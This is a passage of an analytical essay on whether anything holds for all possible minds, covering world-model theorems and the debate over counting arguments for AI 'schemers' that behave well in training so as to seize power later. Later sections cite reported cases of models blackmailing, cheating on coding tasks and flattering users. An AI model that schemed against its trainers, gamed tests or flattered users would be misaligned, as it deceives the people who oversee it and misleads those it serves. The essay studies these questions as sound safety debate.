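Virgo and colleagues' theorem avoids Conant and Ashby's restrictions, but its conclusion is weak. Researchers in artificial life have built many machines that do their job without any apparent model, and the theorem can include them because it allows the model to be trivial. For example, in a room that never leaves the good temperature range, a broken thermostat has one permanent "belief", that the temperature is acceptable. The beliefs also depend on which conditions the observer counts as good, so another observer could attribute different beliefs to the same thermostat. Virgo and colleagues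 acknowledge this, and add that the patterns that make an interpretation possible are real properties of the system. Their proof covers deterministic systems that change in separate steps, and they describe an extension to systems with random behaviour as "not obvious".

### Agents that can reach many goals

Richens and colleagues reach a much stronger conclusion from a much stronger condition. They show that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment. They define a *world model* as an estimate of the probability of every possible next state, given any current state and action. These probabilities are enough to simulate the environment.

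The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which one it is in, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charging station, or a choice between such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to this depth, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. If δ is 0.2, it must achieve at least 80 per cent of the best possible success rate.

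The proof recovers the probabilities from a series of choices the agent makes. Suppose a lever opens a door 70 per cent of the time, and we want to learn this number from the agent's behaviour. The agent's goal is to pull the lever ten times and have the door open either at most r times or more than r times, and it must commit to one of these outcomes at the start. For r = 6, the probability of at most six openings is 0.35, so the best choice is "more than six". For r = 7, the probability of at most seven openings is 0.62, so the best choice is "at most seven".

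An optimal agent therefore changes its choice when r goes from 6 to 7. This happens only if the lever's true rate is between about 0.65 and 0.74, so we learn roughly how often the lever works without pulling it. With 100 pulls, the range would be about 0.01 wide. Repeating this for every action in every state gives the whole world model.

Agents that aren't optimal may switch at the wrong point, which makes the estimate less accurate. If P is the true probability, Richens and colleagues show that the error is at most

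√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, δ = 0 and a depth of n = 51, the error bound is 0.1. At a depth of 5,001, it falls to 0.01. Even if the agent succeeds only one per cent as often as the best possible agent, a large enough depth makes the error as small as we like.

The theorem allows an agent to be ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.001 and n is 51, the error can be about 0.006, six times the true probability, so the agent may not know whether the event ever happens. Richens and colleagues prove in a second theorem that agents that pursue only immediate goals need no world model. For example, an agent that only needs a door to open on the next step just has to know which of two buttons is more likely to open it. It would make the same choice whether the probabilities were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1.

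Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that didn't meet the theorem's condition, because each agent failed completely at some goals. They trained these agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and they became more accurate as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

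### What the world-model theorem leaves out

The theorem shows that the agent's behaviour contains the information in a world model. It doesn't show that the agent uses a model to plan, and Richens and colleagues say that they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows. Suppose a designer wrote a table listing the right action for every goal and every history. An agent that only looked up actions in this table would satisfy the theorem, because anyone with the table could work out the probabilities. Whether such an agent "has" a model depends on what "model" means. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* looks for a definition that would include even weak senses of the word, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds "world model" surprisingly ambiguous, since researchers use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for predictions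 of this kind.

The real world doesn't meet all the assumptions either, because some changes, such as an egg breaking or an agent dying, can't be undone, and no agent sees the world's full state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that act partly at random. It also shows that even agents with a narrower range of abilities contain enough information for a model.

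If two features of the environment change together, the agent can achieve its goals without knowing which one causes the other. But Richens and Everitt showed in 2024 that an agent needs causal knowledge if it has to adapt to a large enough variety of changes in the environment itself.

Despite these gaps, the theorem is a good example of a universal claim that covers minds nobody has imagined, because it makes no assumption about what the agent is made of or how it learned. The little grey man could damage an agent's knowledge of the lever. But if he did enough damage that nobody could recover the lever's rate from the agent's choices, the agent would start to fail at some of its goals, and the theorem would no longer apply to it. A mind with no world model is still possible, but it can't have the abilities the theorem requires.

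### Do intelligent minds become alike?

Will Newsome, a commenter on the 2008 post, was annoyed that Yudkowsky seemed to ignore convergence among increasingly intelligent minds. He argued that all optimisation processes have to approximate something like Bayesian decision theory, which means updating beliefs by the rules of probability and choosing the action with the best expected result. He thought that minds converge to some extent on curiosity, altruism and egalitarianism, and suspected that something close to Buddhahood was the only stable end point for a mind on humanity's present course.

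This is a conditional universal claim, or at least a claim about a tendency, that covers minds that are intelligent enough. When another commenter asked for reasons, Newsome gave what he called a sleep-deprived version. He argued that members of an intelligent species evolve together or learn to copy each other. Social animals also meet repeatedly, and repeated games probably lead to cooperation and possibly to altruism. A mind that understands how arbitrarily its preferences arose might become more egalitarian. He also wrote that curiosity is "just a necessary prerequisite for intelligence".

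The argument about repeated games depends on conditions that Newsome left out. Suppose two players each get 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each player cooperates until the other cheats, and then cheats forever. If each round has probability w of being followed by another, a player who keeps cooperating can expect 3/(1 − w) points, and one who starts cheating can expect 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating yields at least as many points when w is one half or more. The reason to cooperate therefore depends on how likely the players are to meet again, and on whether each can punish the other. Cooperating for points isn't altruism, and a mind that has no equals, or that will never meet the others again, doesn't have even this reason to cooperate.

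There is a better argument that all minds are curious. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who updates their beliefs by the rules of probability and maximises expected value never expects to do worse by looking at free information before deciding, provided that looking doesn't change anything else. If a prize of £100 is in one of two boxes, a random choice is worth £50 on average, and a free look inside raises this to £100. Good's result gives such a mind a reason to learn what is relevant to its goals, but no reason to be interested in anything else. The world-model theorem doesn't show that all minds are curious either, because a designer could write the necessary knowledge into a mind that never wants to learn more.

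The other commenters doubted the moral part of the claim most. One replied that simple selfishness is also an attractor, a state that minds tend to move towards, and that it wouldn't take much to make it stable. A mind can make any set of goals stable by removing its impulses to change them. Newsome answered that humanity seems to be becoming more humane over time, and cited the World Values Survey and Abraham Maslow's research on people at the peak of mental health. His critic replied that people's desire to satisfy their own wishes hasn't diminished, and that trends in human values may be weak evidence about an AI, which doesn't have to be a person.

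Another commenter didn't believe that an AI would converge on Buddhahood if its only goal were to prove a given theorem from the standard axioms of set theory. Somebody objected that this goal is less simple than it looks, because a real machine has limited time and has to make decisions while it is still unsure which statements are true. This suggests that the machine would need good methods for handling uncertainty, but nobody in the discussion gave a reason why it would need to be kind.

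## Does the argument tell us what most minds, or the minds we build, are like?

"Some mind lacks curiosity", "most minds lack curiosity" and "the next mind somebody builds will lack curiosity" are three different claims. Yudkowsky's count bears on the first, but people often use it to support the other two.

Suppose every string of exactly a trillion bits is a mind, and one in 2^1000 of them lacks some property X. Then 2^(10^12 − 1000) minds lack X. That number has about 301 billion digits, only 301 fewer digits than the total number of strings, so "some mind lacks X" is true. But a mind drawn at random has only about a one in 10^301 chance of lacking X. If a machine had drawn a billion billion minds at random every second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10^35 in all, its chance of having found even one without X would be about one in 10^265.

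We also can't always infer what the next mind we build will be like from what most possible minds are like. For example, nearly every possible file of a million bytes is random noise, but the files on people's computers are mostly photographs, songs and documents, because people don't choose their files at random. To predict the next file someone saves, we need to know what they use the computer for.

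A claim about most minds therefore requires a way to weight possible minds, which the trillion-bit count doesn't provide. We also can't say what the next mind will be like without knowing something about the process that will produce it.

### Antipredictions

In December 2008, Yudkowsky moved from claims about which minds could exist to claims about which are likely. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, he describes a news story about a new Australian lottery, in which a reporter asked a man in the street for his odds of winning. "Fifty-fifty," the man said, "either I win or I don't." He gave winning and losing equal probability, although only one combination of balls wins and millions lose.

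Yudkowsky calls "You won't win the lottery" an *antiprediction*, a claim that sounds bold only to somebody who pays too much attention to a small part of the possibilities. His main example is "If we meet aliens, they won't have a sense of humor". This sounds very specific to humans because we expect minds to have humour by default, but Yudkowsky says he is only predicting that a point in mind design space lies outside "the narrow hyperplane that contains humor".

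We know the odds in a lottery because the machine makes every combination about equally likely, but no comparable process selects alien minds. In geometry, a hyperplane is a flat slice with no thickness. A random point in a room would almost surely miss such a slice, but only if we measure the room by volume. A list of 2^(10^12) strings doesn't show how thin the slice of minds with humour is, so calling it a narrow hyperplane assumes the answer.

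Another of Yudkowsky's examples shows how much the weighting matters. He argues that an AI which rapidly improves itself will probably do so in fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19, because the range in between is a small target. He admitted that this was a naive version of the argument. At two billion operations per second, 10^15 operations take about six days and 10^19 take about 160 years. Suppose the true number could be anything from 1 to 10^25. If each power of ten is equally likely, the AI has a 60 per cent chance of needing fewer than 10^15 operations and a 16 per cent chance of landing in the middle range. If each *number* is equally likely, those chances fall to one in ten billion and one in a million. The middle range is a small target on both scales, but "less than a week" goes from the most likely outcome to a practically impossible one.

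Some readers noticed that possible does not mean likely. One complained that Yudkowsky kept arguing that an explosive improvement in AI was possible and implying that this made it inevitable. Another doubted that imagining a space with attributes such as humour as its axes tells us much about which minds are really possible, because a mind is possible only if some arrangement of atoms would make it work.

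Carl Shulman, another commenter, defended the expectation of humour. He argued that useful traits will be common among minds, and that if common traits exist, humans probably have a good share of them. Even rhyme, which seems like a human quirk, makes a poem easier to remember for any creature whose memory links similar-sounding words.

To see how Shulman's argument works, suppose an evolved species could have any of 1,000 traits. Ten are so useful that 90 per cent of species have each of them, and the other 990 each occur in 1 per cent of species. Humans would then have about nine useful traits and ten rare ones. If all we know about a trait is that humans have it, the probability that another species has it is about 43 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for a trait picked at random. But if there were 100,000 rare traits, humans would have about a thousand of them, and that probability would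 fall from 43 per cent to below 2 per cent. He is right that a trait's presence in humans is evidence that other species have it, but the strength of that evidence depends on how many of our traits are rare.

Somebody replied that there are probably many other ways to solve whatever problem humour solves, and that a mind that never meets other minds would gain nothing from it. This is a better reason to expect humourless aliens than the small share of possible minds that have humour, because it concerns how minds come to have it.

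### Counting schemers

The same kind of inference later became important in the debate about whether AI systems might deceive the people who train them. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, examined it at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023). He uses *schemer* to mean a model that performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or for other AIs.

Developers usually train a neural network by *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), which repeatedly makes small changes to the network's parameters (its internal numbers) to improve its results on training examples. Carlsmith considers what goals a model that earns high reward in this process might have. Unless it is a schemer, it needs fairly specific goals, such as wanting to do what the trainers reward. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, from paperclips to prime numbers, because behaving well until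 it has more power would help it achieve that goal. Many more goals therefore lead to high reward through scheming than without it, so, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and prefers a "hazy" version, in which there seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless somebody can explain why training would avoid them all. He concedes that this is "not especially principled". The hazy version does not claim that all goals are equally likely, but it does not specify what counts as one "way" either.

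His own estimate was about 25 per cent, for a model somewhat above human level that has coherent goals, understands its situation and was trained in the standard way on varied long-term tasks. This is a personal judgement about a particular training process, not a ratio of two counts.

### The overfitting objection

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024). A model *overfits* if it does well on its training examples but badly on new ones. Only fairly specific functions do well on both, while an overfitted model can do almost anything with new examples. In the parody, "more" models therefore overfit than generalise, so we should expect SGD to produce one that overfits.

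For example, the line y = x passes through the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2). So does the curve y = x + c × x(x − 1)(x − 2), for any number c. At x = 3, the line gives 3 and the curve gives 3 + 6c, which is 33 if c is 5. Infinitely many curves fit the three points and only one of them is the line, but few people who saw those points would predict 33 at x = 3.

Belrose and Pope work out the numbers for an experiment in which a network learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers. The network trained on 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 different functions answer all 992 correctly. If we picked one of these functions at random, the chance that it would get even ten new problems right is about one in 10^43. Yet the trained network did learn to solve problems it hadn't seen. (One such function, written out as a table of answers,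 takes 179 megabytes, so it would fit within the trillion-bit bound about 700 times.)

Trained networks do well on new examples even though they can also represent functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately produced such bad networks by rewarding them for failing on examples outside the training set. In one experiment, ordinary training produced a network that scored 98.5 per cent on new examples. Some networks with nearby parameter settings did just as well on the training examples but scored below 53 per cent on new ones, where guessing would score 50. SGD could have ended at one of these bad networks but reliably didn't.

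Belrose and Pope conclude that both arguments misuse the principle of indifference, since nobody has shown that SGD is equally likely to produce each function or goal that fits its training. They also consider a way to defend the count of goals while rejecting the count of functions. It relies on the philosopher Michael Huemer's view that we may apply indifference only to the more basic variable, the one that explains the other. If a model had a separate slot for its goal, and the rest of the network worked towards whatever goal was in the slot, the goal would explain the behaviour, and we could treat the possible goals as equally likely.

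They answer that networks are unlikely to have such a slot, because keeping abilities ready for every goal one might have takes a lot of resources. They see a goal as a human description of a pattern in behaviour. They imagine a hospital planning system that uses a language model to generate many plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. Even with a vast number of plans to choose from, the system would find plans that fool the classifier rather than plot to blackmail the hospital. One such plan would have staff clean the surgical room forever and never operate.

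The example shows that a part we call an "objective" needn't be what the whole system pursues. But the counting problem remains even if goals are only patterns in behaviour. Two models can behave alike in training and differently afterwards, so we can count those later behaviours instead of goals.

Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge on its own at perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their argument against indifference can't justify such a low figure, because it only removes a reason to expect schemers. They support the figure with evidence about how networks learn. They argue, for example, that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape.

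### What should we count?

Several people who discussed Belrose and Pope's essay thought it had refuted only an argument based on counting functions, and that we should count parameter settings instead. SGD adjusts parameters, and far more parameter settings produce simple functions than complicated ones, so by this count we should expect networks to generalise.

A tiny network shows the difference. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 if ax + by + c is greater than zero and 0 otherwise. If the parameters a, b and c can each be −1 or +1, there are eight settings. Three of them always give 0, one always gives 1, and the other four each compute a different function. Only two of the 16 possible functions of two inputs are constant, but half of the settings compute one of those two, and no setting computes any of ten others.

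Mingard and colleagues studied this bias in larger networks in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). Their networks sorted strings of seven bits into two classes. There are 128 such strings, so there are 2^128 ways to sort them, most of them very complicated. The number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, but the researchers found that the networks' bias towards simple functions almost exactly cancels this growth. When they weakened this bias, the networks generalised less well from simple data. The finding explains why the overfitting count gives the wrong answer. It doesn't show whether a schemer is a simple function, because no way of sorting seven-bit strings resembles a plan to gain power.

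One commenter argued that the simplicity of a goal and the number of goals are two ways of describing the same thing. A list of goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" is much longer than a list that contains only "helpfulness". But "pick a goal at random" is also a short instruction, and every way of filling in the remaining bits gives a different goal. The same effect gives a short program a large share of all strings.

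Whether many goals together outweigh a simpler one depends on how many there are and how long each goal's description is. Suppose a helpful goal takes 20 bits to describe and each rival goal takes 30, and that each extra bit halves a goal's weight. A single rival then has about a thousandth of the helpful goal's weight. With 100 rivals, the helpful goal has 91 per cent of the total weight. With 1,000 it has about half, and with a million it has 0.1 per cent. Nobody knows these numbers for a real network, or even what language to describe the goals in.

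A sceptical reader asked what counting possibilities adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Somebody answered that we can multiply the number of possibilities by their relative probabilities, and that on every reasonable weighting most of the total falls on goals humans wouldn't want. The sceptic replied that this argument seems to rule out things deep learning already does, such as following instructions in languages that the instruction training didn't cover.

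The sceptic also cited a 2023 study in which Langosco and colleagues trained a program on a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places in about 2 per cent of the training games, the problem disappeared. An astronomical number of strange rules would also have fitted those games, but the program learned none of them.

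The best reply on the other side is that we can detect an overfitted network by testing it on new examples, but a capable schemer would pass those tests. One commenter argued that *every* goal is compatible with success in training, because a model with any goal can pursue it by giving the right answers for now. The evidence that networks generalise well therefore doesn't show which goals they have. The commenter accepted that the game-playing program was nowhere near capable of scheming, and that counting arguments would provide negligible evidence if scheming were ruled out for other reasons. The commenter also accepted that deception takes extra computation, since a schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its story, though this might count for very little.

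This reply weakens the parody but doesn't support the counting argument. The prediction based on counting overfitted networks could be tested, and it was wrong. If schemers pass every test, the prediction based on counting goals can't be refuted in the same way, so people who rely on it need other evidence that SGD treats goals roughly as the count assumes.

### Random goals and random chords

*Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to explain why a count of possible goals gives no definite probability. The paradox concerns an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on a circle. How likely is a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, to be longer than a side of the triangle?

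If we choose the two endpoints at random, the answer is 1/3. If we turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first endpoint, the chord is longer than a side only when the second endpoint falls on the third of the circle between the other two corners. If we instead choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at a right angle, the answer is 1/2, because the point has to be in the half of the radius nearer the centre. If we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc, the answer is 1/4, because the midpoint has to lie in a central circle with half the radius and so a quarter of the area. The question therefore has no single answer until we specify how to choose the chord at random.

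A commenter replied that the paradox doesn't remove the worry about AI. There may be many ways to spread our uncertainty over possible minds, but almost none of them give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The essay's writer called this a counting argument about counting arguments, with the same weakness. The objection is fair if "almost none" means a share of all weightings. But the commenter could also mean that every weighting anyone has a reason to propose gives such minds a small share, which would support the pessimists. The three methods of choosing a random chord, for example, disagree, but their answers all fall between 1/4 and 1/2.

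The commenter then proposed a definite space, all the possible parameter settings of an enormous neural network, and said that some fraction of them would produce a superintelligence and a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. The writer agreed that this was a more reasonable starting point, and answered with an example from biology. Of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, a vanishing fraction would give it legs, and most would produce blobs of brain or something similar. But evolution selects for legs in many environments, and what it selects for matters far more than the fraction of sequences that code for legs. Someone who reasoned from that fraction would wrongly expect animals smarter than a mouse to have no legs.

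We know about legs from seeing animals, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, and the writer doesn't claim to know how hard it is to build a selection process that reliably produces a friendly one. The writer thinks counting arguments provide some evidence, but weaker evidence the less they reflect how developers actually train AI systems.

The commenter largely agreed that the outcome depends mostly on the details of training, and illustrated this with made-up figures. A random superintelligent network might have a one in 10^9999 chance of being friendly. Training on existing data could raise the chance to around 20 per cent, and further training to perhaps 50. If anything like this is right, almost all the information in the final estimate comes from beliefs about training.

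### Alien drives and human drives

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the book's claim that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however people train it. It also quotes the book's online appendix, which argues that many possible goals could lead an AI to enjoy playing a friendly role, and that most of those goals turn out badly once the AI pursues them in earnest.

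The appendix counts goals that fit an AI's observed behaviour, so it doesn't rely on all of mind design space. Belrose and Pope criticised the step from "most possible goals" to what an actual AI will want. Yudkowsky and Soares also support their conclusion with an analogy to evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for surviving and reproducing, but it would have been hard to predict from this that humans would love ice cream. This analogy is an argument about how training works, and it could be right even if the counting argument fails.

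Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize, answer the appendix with an analogy. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone. They argue that nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one, even though one could say that most possible goals related to sharing cookies aren't generous.

They are right that the number of sinister motives one can list is no reason to suspect a coworker. But we trust coworkers partly because we know a great deal about people, who share a brain architecture and have long shared food with one another. We have no comparable record for superintelligent AI. The cookie example shows that background knowledge can outweigh a count of possible motives, but the two sides disagree about whether we have such knowledge about AI.

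Barnett and colleagues argue that we do have evidence about the minds we build, and that it favours human-like minds. The appendix lists cases that Yudkowsky and Soares take as evidence of "alien drives". For instance, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tasks, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT became extremely sycophantic after an update. Barnett and colleagues reply that people also blackmail, cheat and flatter, and that Hitler was human. They think a theory of "human drives" fits every case on the list better than a theory of alien ones.

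This evidence against alien drives has a weakness, because a model trained on human text would have learned what blackmail looks like whatever its drives were. Still, the list doesn't favour alien drives over human ones, as Yudkowsky and Soares needed it to. A reader of the essay added that AI preferences don't have to be alien to be dangerous. Humans have many conflicting preferences, and a human who became superintelligent could also cause a disaster.

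### How far does human data reach?

Because so many kinds of minds are possible, we have reason to ask for an explanation whenever an artificial mind resembles a human one. There are about 10^143 strings of 100 characters made from 26 letters and a space. By Claude Shannon's rough estimate, English carries about one bit of information per letter, so only about 10^30 of these strings would be passable English. A machine that keeps producing English therefore can't be doing so by chance. Language models do it because they learned from text that people wrote.

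The example also shows how easily a suitable process can produce a result that a count makes look improbable. In 2024, van Rooij and coauthors claimed to have proved that nobody can feasibly achieve human-like intelligence by learning from data. According to *Counting arguments and AI*, their case relies on even a fifteen-minute conversation having about 10^270 possible situations. The paper replies that the problems people want to solve aren't random. They resemble one another, so a method that works on some tends to work on others. The argument therefore failed for much the same reason as the overfitting count.

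If training on human data explains why models write like people, it may also explain any human-like values they have. Barnett and colleagues give the strongest form of this argument. Natural selection acts directly only on the genome, not on what an animal learns during its life. SGD adjusts every parameter of a network directly, much as learning changes the connections in a brain. They therefore expect a much closer match between what a network trains on and what it ends up caring about. They point out that someone raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too.

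Others think human data shapes a model's output much more than its preferences. In *Claude's new constitution*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, a commenter called Anthropic's model Claude "a bizarre alien mind with crazily alien preferences" and said people have only a very limited ability to inspect or steer those preferences. The commenter doubted that Claude would reach the same conclusions about good and bad as humans would after millennia of thinking and transforming themselves. They compared Claude to an alien life form found in space and made much more intelligent, and contrasted this with enhancing a human, who would start with human preferences.

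The two sides could agree about everything a model has done so far, just as the line and the curve agree at the first three points. They disagree about what it would do with much greater abilities and in unfamiliar situations. Neither the person who condemns lending at interest nor the alien from space is a good comparison for a language model. The person had a human brain and a human upbringing, and the alien had neither. A language model has no human brain, but it has learned from an enormous amount of human writing.
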